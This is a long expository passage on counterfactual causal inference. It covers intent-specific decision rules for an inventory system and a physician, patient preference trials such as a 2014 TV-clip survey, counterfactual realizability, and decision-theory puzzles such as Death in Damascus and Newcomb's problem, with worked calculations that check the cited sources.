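| System orders only when the store is empty | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| System orders only when the store is full | 0.82 | 8.2 |
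| System reverses the manager's intended order | 0.90 | 9.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer doing what the manager wants. Taking her intention into account adds another 0.08 per day. This gain is small because H is so predictable. If H were 1 on only half of the days, the best stock-only rule would earn 0.5, while reversing her intended decision would still earn 0.9.

The tutorial derives the stock-only rule correctly but later gives it as "order only when empty", the second row of the table.

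### Turning the problem into an ordinary one

A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choice in which an agent sees the current state, picks an action, and receives a reward. The probabilities of the reward and of the next state depend only on the current state and action, so the agent can ignore everything earlier. Standard methods exist for finding the best policy in such a process.

The store already has this form for a system that ignores the manager, with the stock as the state. For a system that consults her, Bareinboim and colleagues enlarge the state to the pair (s, i), the stock and the intended order. This gives four states instead of two, and the policy becomes a rule π(x | s, i). The state doesn't have to include earlier days because H is new each day. Today's pair determines today's H, which together with the action and demand determines tomorrow's stock. Tomorrow's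 intended order depends only on tomorrow's stock and tomorrow's H.

For example, suppose the store is empty, the manager intends not to order, and the system agrees. H must be 0, so the store will still be empty tomorrow with probability 0.9. If it is, she will intend to order with probability 0.9. The four possible pairs of stock and intention for tomorrow have these probabilities: 0.81 for empty and order, 0.09 for empty and not order, 0.09 for full and not order, and 0.01 for full and order. The tutorial's table has 0.09 in place of 0.81, so its probabilities add up to 0.28 instead of 1.

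A Bellman equation says that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards. With the intended order included, it is

Q(s, i, x) = E[Y_x | S = s, I = i] + 0.9 × (the average over tomorrow's pairs (s', i') of the highest Q(s', i', x'))

The average uses the probabilities that follow from s, i and x. The ordinary version is the same without i and i'.

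In this store, reversing the manager earns 0.9 in every state, so the best future has the same value V from every state. Solving V = 0.9 + 0.9V gives V = 9. Following the manager once and reversing her from then on is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2. The solution is 9 when x differs from i and 8.2 when they agree.

The tutorial's table gives 9 for the first case and 1 for the second, but the second value should be 0.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2. A value of 1 is what following the manager forever would give, so the table seems to mix two different policies. The recommendation to reverse is still correct, but the table makes the loss from a single day of obedience look ten times as large as it is, 8 instead of 0.8.

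The example doesn't need planning, because neither stock level is better than the other. Suppose we add a storage cost c for each day that begins with a full store. If the store is empty, reversing the manager's order makes it full the next day with probability 0.9, while following her order does so with probability 0.1. If the store is full, the order has no effect on the next day's stock. Solving the equation again shows that if c exceeds about 1.83, more than twice the best average daily profit, the system should follow her when the store is empty. The best policy then depends on both the stock and the intended order.

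### Learning the values

A system that doesn't know the equations can learn by intercepting the manager's intended orders. Bareinboim and colleagues adapted a standard learning algorithm to record each intended order before choosing its own. They compared the two versions over 5,000 episodes of ten days each. The standard version can't avoid losing at least 0.08 units per day on average, or 4,000 units over the simulation. The adapted version's losses per episode shrink as it learns.

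The subtraction used in the casino example also works here. When the store is empty, not ordering would earn 0.82 in a randomized trial. The manager intends not to order on 10% of those days, and in the records she earns 0.1 when she carries out that intention. Writing z for the profit from not ordering when she intends to order, we have 0.82 = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9z, so z is 0.9. The same method gives the probabilities for tomorrow's stock. Laurendeau and colleagues proved that records and a trial are not enough for repeated decisions in general, but they are enough for this store because today's intention gives no information about tomorrow's hidden factor.

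If hidden factors persist, the current pair may not be enough either. Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, prove that the enlarged state can fail when hidden factors also affect the current observed state, even if a system that ignores the human would need no memory. Past intentions then carry extra information. For instance, if roadworks kept customers away for weeks and the manager's orders reflected this only weakly, the system would learn more from her last ten orders than from today's alone. It then has to keep a probability distribution over the hidden factors and update it after each intended order. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, which is much harder to solve.

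### A physician who does worse than chance

Zhang and Bareinboim's own example is a physician who sees a patient regularly and decides each time whether to give a drug. The physician knows the patient's hormone level S, mood M and socioeconomic status E, and makes the decision X by the rule X = S XOR M XOR E. An automated system receives only S, because the hospital withholds M and E for privacy. At every visit, M and E are each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

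From the paper's probability tables, we can work out how often the patient is healthy in the long run:

| Who chooses the treatment | Share of visits at which the patient is healthy |
|---|---|
| Physician | 22% |
| Coin flip | 52% |
| Best rule using only the hormone level | 54% |
| System that reverses the physician's intention | 82% |

The physician chooses treatments much worse than a coin flip would, yet knowing her intention improves the system's results by 28 percentage points. Given S, her intention shows whether M and E are equal, which is all the system needs to choose the better treatment. It also reveals some of the information the hospital meant to keep private.

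Zhang and Bareinboim report total rewards of 4,649, 12,147, 12,162 and 19,650 for these four policies. The order agrees with the table, but the totals must be on a different scale, because the discounted sum defined in the paper can't exceed 100.

One argument is that people remain useful even after a system has learned everything about its environment, as long as they respond to something its sensors don't detect. This contradicts the common view that people are needed only to train the system. The argument is correct if the sensors are fixed, though a hospital might prefer to give the system better ones.

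### Limiting how often the system asks

Consulting the manager every day takes up her time. Bareinboim and colleagues call a system "autonomous" if it ignores her and "semi-autonomous" if it uses her intention. They treat autonomy, meaning the machine's independence, as desirable in itself. The manager has no authority under either system, and the semi-autonomous one reverses every order she proposes.

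A hybrid policy balances autonomy against performance by adding a decision each day. The system first looks at the stock and decides whether to ask the manager for the intended order. If it asks, it can use both the stock and the intended order; otherwise it can use only the stock. The share of days on which it asks must not exceed a limit δ.

In the inventory example, asking is worth 0.08 at every stock level, so the best average profit under a limit δ on asking is 0.82 + 0.08δ. Limits of 10%, 50% and 90% give discounted totals of 8.28, 8.60 and 8.92. In the tutorial's simulations, profit also rises steadily with the limit, toward the result of asking every day.

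When to ask would matter more if the manager's answers were only sometimes informative. Suppose she always orders when the store is empty and responds to H only when the store is full. Asking is then worth nothing on empty days and 0.08 on full days, so the system should ask only on full days.

The planning algorithm handles such cases by searching over discounted counts of how often each combination of stock, intended order, realized order and asking occurs. Total profit and the limit on asking are both weighted sums of these counts, so the problem would be a linear program, which computers solve easily, if it didn't need two more conditions. The order must not depend on the intention when the system hasn't asked, and the decision to ask must not depend on an intention the system hasn't yet seen. Both conditions involve ratios of counts, which makes the problem nonlinear, so the researchers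 solve it with approximation methods.

It seems we can avoid this difficulty by splitting each day into two steps. In the first, the system sees only the stock and either places an order or asks for the intention. If it asks, there is a second step, in which it also sees the intention and then places an order. The two conditions then hold automatically, and the problem is a linear program again. This works because the chance of each intention depends only on the current stock.

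In the physician example, the hybrid policies with limits of 10%, 50% and 90% achieved totals of 13,023, 15,580 and 18,736. They gained about 11%, 46% and 88% of the possible improvement over never asking, so the benefit was again roughly proportional to the number of questions. The limits weren't exact in the simulations, and the policy with a 30% limit asked at about 34% of visits, perhaps because the limit applies to discounted visits or because the solution was approximate.

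### If the manager changes her rule

All these results assume that the manager keeps using the rule I = S XOR H, however often the system overrules her. In the simulations she proposes a losing order every day, even though she sees the system do the opposite and make money, whereas a real manager would probably notice the pattern within a week.

| What the manager now proposes | Profit if the system keeps reversing | Best possible profit |
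|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 0.90 | 0.90, by reversing |
| The opposite of before | 0.10 | 0.90, by following |
| To order whenever the store is empty | 0.82 | 0.82, by reversing or ignoring her |
| An order chosen by coin flip | 0.50 | 0.82, by ignoring her |

The second row could describe a manager who has learned which orders earn more, or one who still believes in her old orders and proposes the opposite so that the system will carry them out. Her proposals reveal H as well as before, but their meaning has changed. If she proposes the opposite of her old rule on a randomly chosen fraction q of days, the reversing system earns 0.9 − 0.8q. Once q exceeds 10%, it earns less than a system that ignores her.

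The third row describes a manager who no longer looks at H, whatever it is, and follows a habit instead. Consulting her then wastes time but does no harm.

A system that keeps learning would soon notice a complete switch, because three reversals in a row without a profit would happen only one time in a thousand under the old rule. It could then start following her. But if she is trying to get her own way, she will respond by proposing what she really wants, and the system will have to switch back. Neither side's rule is then fixed, and the values in the Bellman equation no longer describe what will happen. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) studies people who learn from repeated interactions with an algorithm, but leaves those who act strategically to future research.

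The intended decision is still defined if the manager adapts to being overruled, because we can add her memory of past overrides to the inputs of her decision equation. Zhang and Bareinboim's most general model allows this, since it lets past actions affect hidden factors. To use it for planning, though, the system would need information about how being overruled changes her. Ordinary records can't provide that, because nobody overruled her when they were made.

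The initiation regimes of Laurendeau and colleagues avoid most of the problem because they stop consulting the manager after the first override. In this store, the best such regime reverses her order on the first day and then bases its decisions only on the stock. Its discounted total is 0.9 + 0.9 × 8.2 = 8.28, so it keeps only a tenth of the advantage of consulting her every day. This equals the total for the hybrid policy with a 10% limit, because the first day carries a tenth of the total weight.

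It may be better to find out what the manager is responding to. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* found that real store managers improved on an automated ordering system by considering the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from keeping products in stock, both of which the system left out. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and outperformed the managers by spreading the handling work more evenly, with similar inventory levels.

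## Asking people what they intend before they act

The store's system learns every intended order before it places its own, and the manager always states her intention correctly. Real people usually act without first stating what they intend, so only the action is recorded. To find out how a different action would have turned out for them, an experimenter has to record what they intend before they act. The accuracy of the answer then depends on how accurately that intention was recorded.

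### Intercepting a choice

Interception, as used with the gamblers, works for any decision. The experimenter records what the person intends to do just before they would act, assigns an action at random, and averages the outcomes separately for each combination of intention and action.

Suppose Nora does this on 400 dry mornings. With her hand on the bicycle lock or her train ticket, she writes down which one it is, and then tosses a coin to decide how she travels. If every count came out exactly at its expected value, she would have these results:

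| Quick trips | Coin sent her by bicycle | Coin sent her by train |
|---|---|---|
| Was about to cycle | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Was about to take the train | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The 70% at the top right is E[Y_train | I = cycle], which she could not have found from either her notebook or a forced experiment. In a real series of this length, each percentage would have a margin of error of up to about 10 points.

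The calculation is valid because, when a coin sets the action,

E[Y | I = i, X = x] = E[Y_x | I = i, X = x] = E[Y_x | I = i]

The first step follows from the consistency rule. The second holds because the coin is unrelated to Nora's departure time and to everything else that affects her trip. The coin need not be fair, and its bias may depend on the recorded intention, so a learning algorithm can favor whichever option looks better in each row. But if Nora ignored the coin on icy mornings, the two columns would no longer describe comparable days.

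Andrew Forney's lecture notes, *Probabilistic Counterfactuals*, compare intercepting an intended action to breaking a bad habit, where a person notices the habitual action coming and does something else. The notes divide every decision into two steps, forming an intention and acting on it. Ordinary randomization replaces both steps, while interception replaces only the action.

### Why researchers thought it impossible

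Researchers long assumed that no experiment could directly measure a quantity like E[Y_train | I = cycle]. Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl explain why in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012). Asking about Y_x among people who did x' combines the action x with evidence that contradicts it, and no experiment can create a situation in which "the same person is both given and not given treatment".

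Interception sorts people by what they were about to do. Someone can be about to take the train and then cycle instead, without contradiction.

Forney's UCLA dissertation, *A Framework for Empirical Counterfactuals, or For All Intents, a Purpose*, calls the method "intent-specific decision-making" and reports that simulations and experiments with human subjects support it. The human evidence matters because simulations with perfectly accurate reports can't show how well the method works when people give mistaken or dishonest answers. According to the lecture notes, the trial that records doctors' intentions has been tested only in theory.

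### Trials that ask for a preference

For decades, medical researchers and political scientists have asked people which treatment they prefer, usually for a different reason. A treatment might help only the people who would choose it, but an ordinary trial measures just the average effect across all participants. Trials that take this into account are called patient preference trials, even when the participants aren't patients.

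The designs differ in whom they ask and whom they randomize. One common version asks people whether they have a preference and randomizes only those who don't, which avoids forcing anybody but reveals nothing about people who do. Another asks everyone and then randomizes everyone. A third asks no one and randomly assigns people either to a group that may choose or to a group that must take the treatment it is assigned.

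In *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019) combined the last two. Everyone states a preference and is then randomly assigned either to choose a treatment freely or to receive a random one. They wanted to estimate E[Y_a − Y_b | C = c], where C is the treatment a person chooses when free to choose. This is the average effect of treatment a instead of b among people who would choose c, so it is the difference between two intent-specific outcomes.

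With two treatments, researchers don't need the stated preferences. They can use the subtraction from the casino example, with the group that chooses freely in place of the casino's floor records and the other group in place of the inspectors' experiment. With three or more treatments, the subtraction leaves unknown terms, as it did with four slot machines. Knox and colleagues used the stated preferences to limit how large those terms could be.

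They tried the design in June 2014 on 3,023 American adults recruited by a survey company. The treatments were short television clips. Two were about energy policy and came from political programs, *The Rachel Maddow Show* on the left-leaning channel MSNBC and *The O'Reilly Factor* on the right-leaning Fox News. The other two came from a cooking show and a show about dirty jobs, and the researchers combined them into one "entertainment" treatment. They classed each political clip as coming from the viewer's own side or the other side, treating MSNBC as the Democrats' side and Fox as the Republicans'. The analysis left out people who belonged to neither party.

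Early in the survey, participants saw the four programs with pictures of the hosts and said which they would choose. They then answered unrelated questions during a "washout" period. Next, half of the participants chose a program to watch now, and watched it. The other half watched a program from one of the three categories, chosen at random. Afterwards, everyone rated the clip and said how likely they were to discuss it with a friend.

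### How often people did what they said

In the half that chose freely, 87% picked the kind of program they had named earlier in the same survey. The match was best for entertainment and worst for the other side's program:

| Program named earlier | Share of all participants | Chose it when free to |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 56% | 91% |
| Their own side's | 31% | 83% |
| The other side's | 12% | 78% |

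An analyst who wants to know about the people who would watch a program needs the percentage of its viewers who had named it beforehand. According to the published proportions, about 13% of those who chose freely watched the other side's program, and about 9% had both named it and watched it. So roughly three in ten of its viewers had named something else. The people who say they would watch a program can differ considerably from those who watch it, even if most people watch what they said they would.

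The people who switched also reacted differently. Among viewers who chose their own side's program, those who had named it beforehand gave an average rating of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those who had named entertainment gave 0.60. Analysts who treat the stated preference as the real one assume that such differences cancel out.

### Limits on what the mismatch can hide

Knox and colleagues dropped that assumption and calculated the range of effects that the data allow. Part of their calculation can be done by hand for the people who named their own side's program. When the researchers assigned these people entertainment, 42% said they were likely to discuss it. Judging by the free-choice half, 83% of them would have picked their own side's program, 10% entertainment and 7% the other side's program. In that half, 62% of those who named their own side's program but picked entertainment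 said they were likely to discuss it.

Let u be the unknown figure for the 83% and v the unknown figure for the 7%. Then

0.42 = 0.10 × 0.62 + 0.83 × u + 0.07 × v

Since v is between 0 and 1, u is between about 0.35 and 0.43. Of the same people, 77% were likely to discuss their own side's program if they watched it, so watching it instead of entertainment raised that share by 34 to 42 percentage points.

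The data provide much less information about people who picked their own side's program after naming something else. Including them widens the range to roughly 29 to 46 points, based on rounded figures. Taking stated preferences at face value gives 32 points. So the conclusion that people spread the word about programs they would choose to watch doesn't depend on how honest or consistent they were in the survey.

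Another result does depend on it. When the researchers assigned the clips, even people who had said they would choose the other side's program rated it 0.54 to 0.63 lower than entertainment. The same result would be surprising among people who actually choose such programs, but the range for that group is centered on zero, so the program could make them feel better or worse about the media.

To see how fragile the surprising result was, Knox and colleagues set a limit on how far the average rating could differ between people who name a program and people who choose it. With a limit of 0.03, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and above 0.07, the estimated range itself included zero. The data allowed differences of up to 0.18, so the result has little support.

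They also ran simulations based on the survey. When people who switched didn't differ from the rest, taking stated preferences at face value gave an almost unbiased estimate. When the switchers differed as much as the data allowed, with the agreement rate still at 87%, the bias reached 0.030, about twice the standard error for 3,000 participants. Replacing the stated preferences with pure noise, while keeping the groups alike, gave a bias of 0.038. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the bias is small, because a few unusual switchers can bias the estimate nearly as much as pure noise does.

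### What can go wrong with asking

Knox and colleagues cite research on why people misreport what they would do. People may want to give respectable answers about voting and other sensitive subjects, remember their past behavior poorly, or have trouble predicting their own choices. Questions about hypothetical choices are especially prone to the last problem because the answers have no consequences.

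Some of the 13% may have answered truthfully and then changed their minds. By definition, only the final choice counts as an intended decision, so their later answer is the intention and their earlier one is a forecast of it. Changes of mind seem to have gone in all directions, because the overall shares hardly moved between the first question and the choice. In the half that chose freely, entertainment was at 58% both times.

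Asking can also influence the choice. Survey researchers have found that earlier questions affect later answers by bringing ideas to mind, which is why Knox and colleagues separated the first question from the choice. But the washout between the two included questions about party membership, which might themselves have reminded people which channel favored their party. We can't tell from the study whether the first question had any effect, because everybody answered it. A third group that chose without being asked beforehand would show whether it did.

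A longer washout between the question and the choice reduces the question's influence on the choice, but it also gives people more time to change their minds. Interception leaves almost no gap because it records the choice at the last moment.

How much these problems matter depends on how the answers will be used. Suppose Nora writes down the wrong option on one dry morning in ten, at random, and then does the opposite of what she wrote. Her trips are quick 77.5% of the time instead of 80%. That is still better than the 70% she would get by always cycling, and it would remain better until her error rate reached 40%. Designing a rule that uses people's reports requires knowing how outcomes vary with those reports. A randomized experiment measures this even when people report their intentions inaccurately.

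The same goes for a question that changes the intention. If asking makes Nora think harder, and the coin toss comes after her answer, the experiment correctly measures outcomes for a Nora who has been asked. She can use the result on any morning when somebody asks her in the same way. But her answers shouldn't be combined with the old notebook, because nobody questioned her on those mornings. Knox and colleagues had to worry about misreporting because they wanted to know about viewers at home, whom no researcher questions first.

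Indecision is a different difficulty. According to a summary published by PCORI, an American funder of medical research, new methods for planning two-stage preference trials may not be useful when many patients are undecided. In these trials, some patients choose their treatment and others don't. In the knee arthritis trial described earlier, the physiotherapists had no preference for more than half of their patients. If the physiotherapists had to choose, the decision equation would still give an output for each of these patients, but "no preference" is a truthful answer to a question about preferences. An experimenter who wants the output has to ask which treatment the person is going to pick.

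### Would an intercepted click have been better?

The television study could have used interception. Every participant would click on a program as if about to watch it, and the website would then show a random one. The researchers would know each person's choice and see how people who chose each program reacted to all three treatments, so they would not need to report a range of possible effects.

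The drawback is that people who click on one program and get another may be annoyed, which could affect the study's measure of how they felt about what they watched. All the calculations above assume that a program has the same effect whether someone chose it or had it assigned. This assumption is less plausible when researchers openly overrule a choice than when they assign a program to someone who named a favorite several minutes earlier.

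The assumption may have failed even in the original study. People who had named entertainment rated it 0.68 on average when they chose it and 0.64 when the researchers assigned it. About 91% of the second group would have chosen it anyway. If choosing made no difference, the remaining 9% would have to average about 0.24, well below 0.38, the lowest average for any group in the study. Rounding and chance make the 0.24 very imprecise. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that people who chose freely could pick the cooking show or the one about dirty jobs, while the others got one of the two at random, so "entertainment" was a slightly better treatment for those who chose it.

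An experimenter could reduce both annoyance and careless answers by announcing that a lottery will decide whether each person's choice counts. People who win get the program they named, and people who lose get a random one regardless of their answer. It is then in their interest to name the program they really want, because their answer affects their assignment only if they win. This incentive disappears under a rule like Nora's note, which assigns people the opposite of what they say.

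### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

With interception, experimenters can measure a counterfactual quantity that had seemed impossible to measure, and they may be able to measure others. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) call a distribution realizable if an experimenter can draw samples from it through a sequence of physical actions on one unit at a time, such as one patient or one morning.

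An experimenter may be able to sample a quantity even if it isn't identifiable, meaning that it can't be computed from the available kinds of data. In the casino with four machines, the intent-specific win rates can't be computed from the floor records and the investigator's results, but an experimenter can sample them by intercepting gamblers.

Raghavan and Bareinboim allow an experimenter to select a unit, read a variable's value, and randomize a variable in the ordinary way, which erases its natural value. They add "counterfactual randomization", which keeps the natural value but changes the value that one or more of the variable's direct effects receive. In the simplest case, interception, Nora's decision equation still produces "cycle", but the equation for her trip receives "train".

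The main limitation is that each unit can pass through each causal mechanism only once. A patient who has taken a drug can't go back and not take it. Even an antidote wouldn't restore the original situation, because the patient might have developed a tolerance.

If the experimenter can separately control what each direct effect receives, there is therefore a simple test. The experimenter lists every variable that must take a value to produce the desired quantities, along with the conditions under which it does so. The combination is realizable if and only if no variable appears under two different conditions. Raghavan and Bareinboim also give an algorithm for cases where fewer interventions are available. It goes through the variables in causal order, randomizes where necessary, discards units that receive the wrong random value, and reports failure if the requirements conflict.

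Nora's intention and Y_train together pass the test, because her decision equation runs once, undisturbed, and the trip happens once, by train. The pair Y_train and Y_cycle fails because the same trip would have to happen twice.

On dry mornings when Nora is about to cycle, interception shows that 70% of her trips would be quick by train and 50% by bicycle. It doesn't show on what share of these mornings the train would be quick and the bicycle slow. The data fit any share from 20%, if the bicycle is quick only when the train would be too, to 50%, if the train is quick whenever the bicycle is slow. Nora couldn't narrow this range by tossing more coins. The equations in the first section give 20% because they use the same random number for both modes of transport.

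An assumption can take the place of the missing experiment. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) uses Raghavan and Bareinboim's algorithm to sort a list of six possible experiments. Five are ordinary trials. The sixth is the probability that the first action would succeed and the second would fail for the same unit, which no trial can measure. Setting this probability to zero, based on subject knowledge, means assuming that the second action never does harm. If Nora were sure that the train is never slow when the bicycle would be quick, she could subtract 50% from 70% to get her answer.

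#### A blue car that looks red

Raghavan and Bareinboim's main example of a less obvious quantity that passes concerns traffic cameras. A city wants to know whether an AI system that issues speeding tickets is biased against red cars. The relevant quantity is how likely a ticket would be if the system saw a red car moving exactly as a blue one did. Giving drivers cars of random colors wouldn't measure this, because pedestrians and other drivers may react to a red car in ways that change its speed.

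The auditors can film a blue car and recolor it red in the video. The speed then comes from driving a blue car on a real street, while the ticketing system receives footage of a red one. Each mechanism has run once, under one condition, so the combination is realizable. This works only if the system gets all its information about color from the pixels and the editing changes nothing else.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Counterfactual Structural Causal Bandits*, apply the test to machines that learn which action works best. In their example, a patient describes her health in her own words to an experienced physician, while an AI tool receives a standardized version of her description that may differ. Both assessments influence the treatment. The hospital can try this combination on a real patient because the physician and the tool each assess her once.

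It would fail the test if the physician also relied on the tool's score, and the hospital wanted her to see the score for the original description while the treatment depended on the score for the standardized one. The tool would then have to score the same patient twice. One of Park and Lee's diagrams contains a conflict of this type. A hospital could easily resolve this particular conflict, though. The rule that each mechanism runs only once suits programs less well than patients and train journeys, because software can process two versions of a file without the first run affecting the second.

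Park and Lee prove that adding such actions to ordinary interventions never lowers the best achievable result. To show that it can help, they describe a small model in which W affects the outcome both directly and through Z and then X. Setting W to 0 everywhere gives a 24% chance of success. Letting the outcome receive W = 0 while Z receives W = 1 gives about 88%, according to the paper, though its equations yield about 82%. Setting W to 0 and X to 1 by ordinary intervention also gives 82%, so in this model, changing what Z receives helps only an experimenter who can't set X directly.

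## Death in Damascus: intentions that undermine themselves

When an experimenter intercepts someone's choice, the intention is easy to distinguish from the override. This is harder when the same person forms the intention and decides whether to override it. A gambler alone in the casino has to notice which machine he is about to play, decide whether to go against that inclination, and then act. But deciding to go against it is also a choice, made after the one it replaces.

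### Which moment counts

Bareinboim and colleagues count only the last choice before execution as the intended decision. But they also want actors to intercept their own choices and deliberate about them before acting.

Taken literally, these two instructions lead to a regress. Suppose a gambler is about to play M1 and knows that he should do the opposite of what he intends. He switches to M2, which becomes his last choice before execution and therefore his intention, so by the same rule he should switch back to M1. If we number the machines 0 and 1, an intention that obeys the rule must satisfy I = 1 − I, which neither 0 nor 1 does.

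He can escape by applying the rule only once. A structural causal model computes its variables in order, so each stage of his thinking can have its own variable. Let I₀ be his habitual choice, I₁ the choice after one reversal, and I₂ the choice after two. We can work out I₀ from any of them, so they all carry the same information about drunkenness and blinking lights. But the casino's win rates describe people who chose by habit alone, so he has to look them up using I₀. If he then plays I₁, he wins 45% of the time. If he treats I₁ as a fresh intention and reverses again, he returns to his original machine and wins 15% of the time.

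The relevant intention is therefore the output of the same decision process that produced the data. This is the last choice a gambler makes before acting if he has never heard of the rule, or before looking at the win rates if he applies the rule to himself.

### The appointment in Aleppo

This escape depends on the hidden factors staying the same while the gambler changes his mind. It isn't clear that they do in *Death in Damascus*, a story the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978.

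A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo that night, but the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death works from an appointment book, and the man dies if and only if the book lists the city he will be in. The entries date from weeks earlier and rest on highly reliable predictions. The man knows all this, so he would take being in either city as strong evidence that Death has an appointment with him there.

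*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) follows the man's reasoning. If he thinks the book lists Damascus, Aleppo looks better. Once he expects to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think the book lists Aleppo, so Damascus looks better, and so on. This resembles the gambler's regress, except that each change of mind seems to give him new evidence about where Death will be.

### Two models of the appointment book

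The story leaves open whether the predictions concern the man's first inclination or the place where he ends up, so we can write a structural causal model for each. These models are not Gibbard and Harper's, and the predictions' 90% accuracy is an assumption.

In both models, a hidden temperament U inclines half of all men to stay in Damascus and half to flee to Aleppo. The other equations are:

I = U

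X = π(I), where π is the man's policy

Y = 1 (he survives) if X differs from D, Death's location, and Y = 0 otherwise

In the first model, the city where Death waits (D) matches the city the man is inclined to go to (I) with probability 0.9. Death's book was written before the man formed his inclination, so the inclination doesn't affect the book. Instead, his temperament influences both. If he is inclined to go to Aleppo, he has a 10% chance of surviving there and a 90% chance if he reverses his intention and goes to Damascus.

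In the second model, D equals X with probability 0.9, so Death is in the city the man goes to nine times out of ten, whatever he intended. His chance of survival is 10% for every combination of intention and action, so acting against his intention doesn't improve it.

Ordinary records can't distinguish the two models, because in both, 10% of the men in each city survive. An experiment that assigned each man's city by coin flip could distinguish them, because 50% would survive in the first model and 10% in the second.

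The regret decision criterion, which picks the best action given the current intention, is therefore useful only if the hidden factors vary with the intention but do not change when the final act does. This condition fails in the second model, where Death's location changes with the act.

The second model fits a Death who follows the man around better than it fits the book, because tomorrow's journey would have to influence an entry written weeks ago. But even without backward influence, the man can fail to escape by reversing his inclination if the predictor knew both his temperament and the rule he would apply to his inclinations. The book then predicts the rule's output, again with 90% accuracy.

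| Chance of survival | Book predicts the first inclination | Death follows the man | Book allows for the man's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| He does as he is inclined | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| He reverses his inclination | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| He always goes to Aleppo | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| He tosses a coin that nobody can predict | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| He follows his inclination, but a stranger unexpectedly sends him to the other city | 90% | 10% | 90% |

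The last column shows the first model with the reversal moved into the decision equation. The man's intention is now the result of his whole thought process, which includes the rule, and only something outside that process can override it. So which moment counts depends partly on which stage of his thinking the predictor foresaw.

### Choosing what one would still choose

Decision theorists were already arguing about choices that serve as evidence. Richard Jeffrey's theory, now the standard version of evidential decision theory, rates an act by the expected outcome given that one performs it, E[Y | X = x]. Causal decision theory rates an act by the outcome one expects it to cause, given one's beliefs about the things the act can't affect.

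The two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would also take a second box, which contains $1,000. Under evidential theory, you should take only the closed box, because people who do so tend to find the million. Under causal theory, you should take both, because the contents of the boxes are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

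Jeffrey came to think that his theory gave the wrong answer here. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* explains that he responded to such challenges in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* with a doctrine called ratificationism. Rabinowicz (2012), in *Ratifiability and stability*, gives its maxim as making decisions that one can ratify once one has made them. Somebody who has decided to take only the closed box expects the million to be inside, and so would expect to gain by taking both. Only the decision to take both boxes is therefore ratifiable.

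Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a precise definition. An act is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher causal expected utility on the supposition that one performs the act. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, supposes instead that one has irrevocably decided on the act, which keeps the decision separate from its execution. If we treat that decision as the intention, his version becomes

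E[Y_a | I = a] ≥ E[Y_x | I = a] for every action x

An action is then ratifiable exactly when people who intend it can't do better by switching. Both intensive care and ward care are ratifiable in the imaginary hospital, but neither machine is ratifiable in the casino, and neither city is ratifiable in the first model of the appointment book.

Ratifiability by itself only rules options out, and in Death in Damascus it rules out both cities. The regret decision criterion still selects an action, because it treats the switch as an override that brings no new evidence.

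The criterion also takes the intention as given, which can be a weakness. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" who rewards people for doing what he predicted, with 1 unit for the first act and 2 for the second, and gives them nothing if he predicted wrongly. Both acts are ratifiable. Suppose the demon always predicts people's inclinations correctly, and 90% of people incline to the first act. Under the criterion, everyone follows their inclination and they receive 1.1 units on average, although those who inclined to the first act would have received 2 each if they had inclined to the second. Skyrms himself uses the example to prove that evidential and causal evaluations need not converge as the moment of choice approaches.

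He also proves that someone who is certain she will maximize expected utility after deliberating, and who knows how she would break any tie, must also be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. If a "mean demon" punishes people for doing what he predicted, no act is ratifiable, so nobody can consistently know both of these things about herself. The gambler's equation I = 1 − I has no solution for much the same reason.

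### Awareness of one's own inclinations

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells defended evidential theory in another way. He argued that a hidden cause can affect a rational person's choice only through that person's beliefs and desires. People who know their own beliefs and desires therefore already have all the evidence about the hidden cause that their choice could give them. In statistical terms, this knowledge screens off the hidden cause from the act. Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* discusses arguments of this kind for the conclusion that an ideal agent who applies evidential theory properly will take both boxes.

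In the later text *Decision*, Jeffrey studies a similar structure using the statistician R. A. Fisher's hypothesis that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer, in which case smoking itself would be harmless. The hypothesis was wrong, but it makes a clear example. Jeffrey supposes that 30% of smokers have the bad version of the gene. Of these, 90% continue to smoke and 20% get cancer. Among the other smokers, 50% continue and 1% get cancer. As a result, 9.3% of those who continue get cancer, compared with 2.5% of those who quit.

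With Jeffrey's values for smoking and cancer, evidential decision theory initially favors quitting by 1.8 units. But continuing would be better by 4.2 units if the smoker became certain that he had the bad gene, and by almost 5 if he became certain that he had the good one. Jeffrey remarks that such a smoker is not so much making up his mind as "trying to discover how it is already made up".

We can get the same reversal from the smoker's intention, without testing for the gene. Under Fisher's hypothesis, smokers who are about to continue have a 9.3% chance of cancer whether they continue or quit, and those who are about to quit have a 2.5% chance either way. Continuing is better by 4.6 units for the first group and 4.9 for the second. Once we know the intention, the act carries no further information about the hidden factor, so evidential and causal calculations agree. Interception works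 for the same reason, and Eells relied on this independence.

Eells's argument requires people to know their own beliefs and desires, whereas the gamblers need to know only which machine they are about to play. Eells wanted to show that an act's value as evidence stops mattering once people know their inclinations, but the regret decision criterion uses the inclination itself as evidence. A man who notices he is about to flee to Aleppo can infer that Death is probably there.

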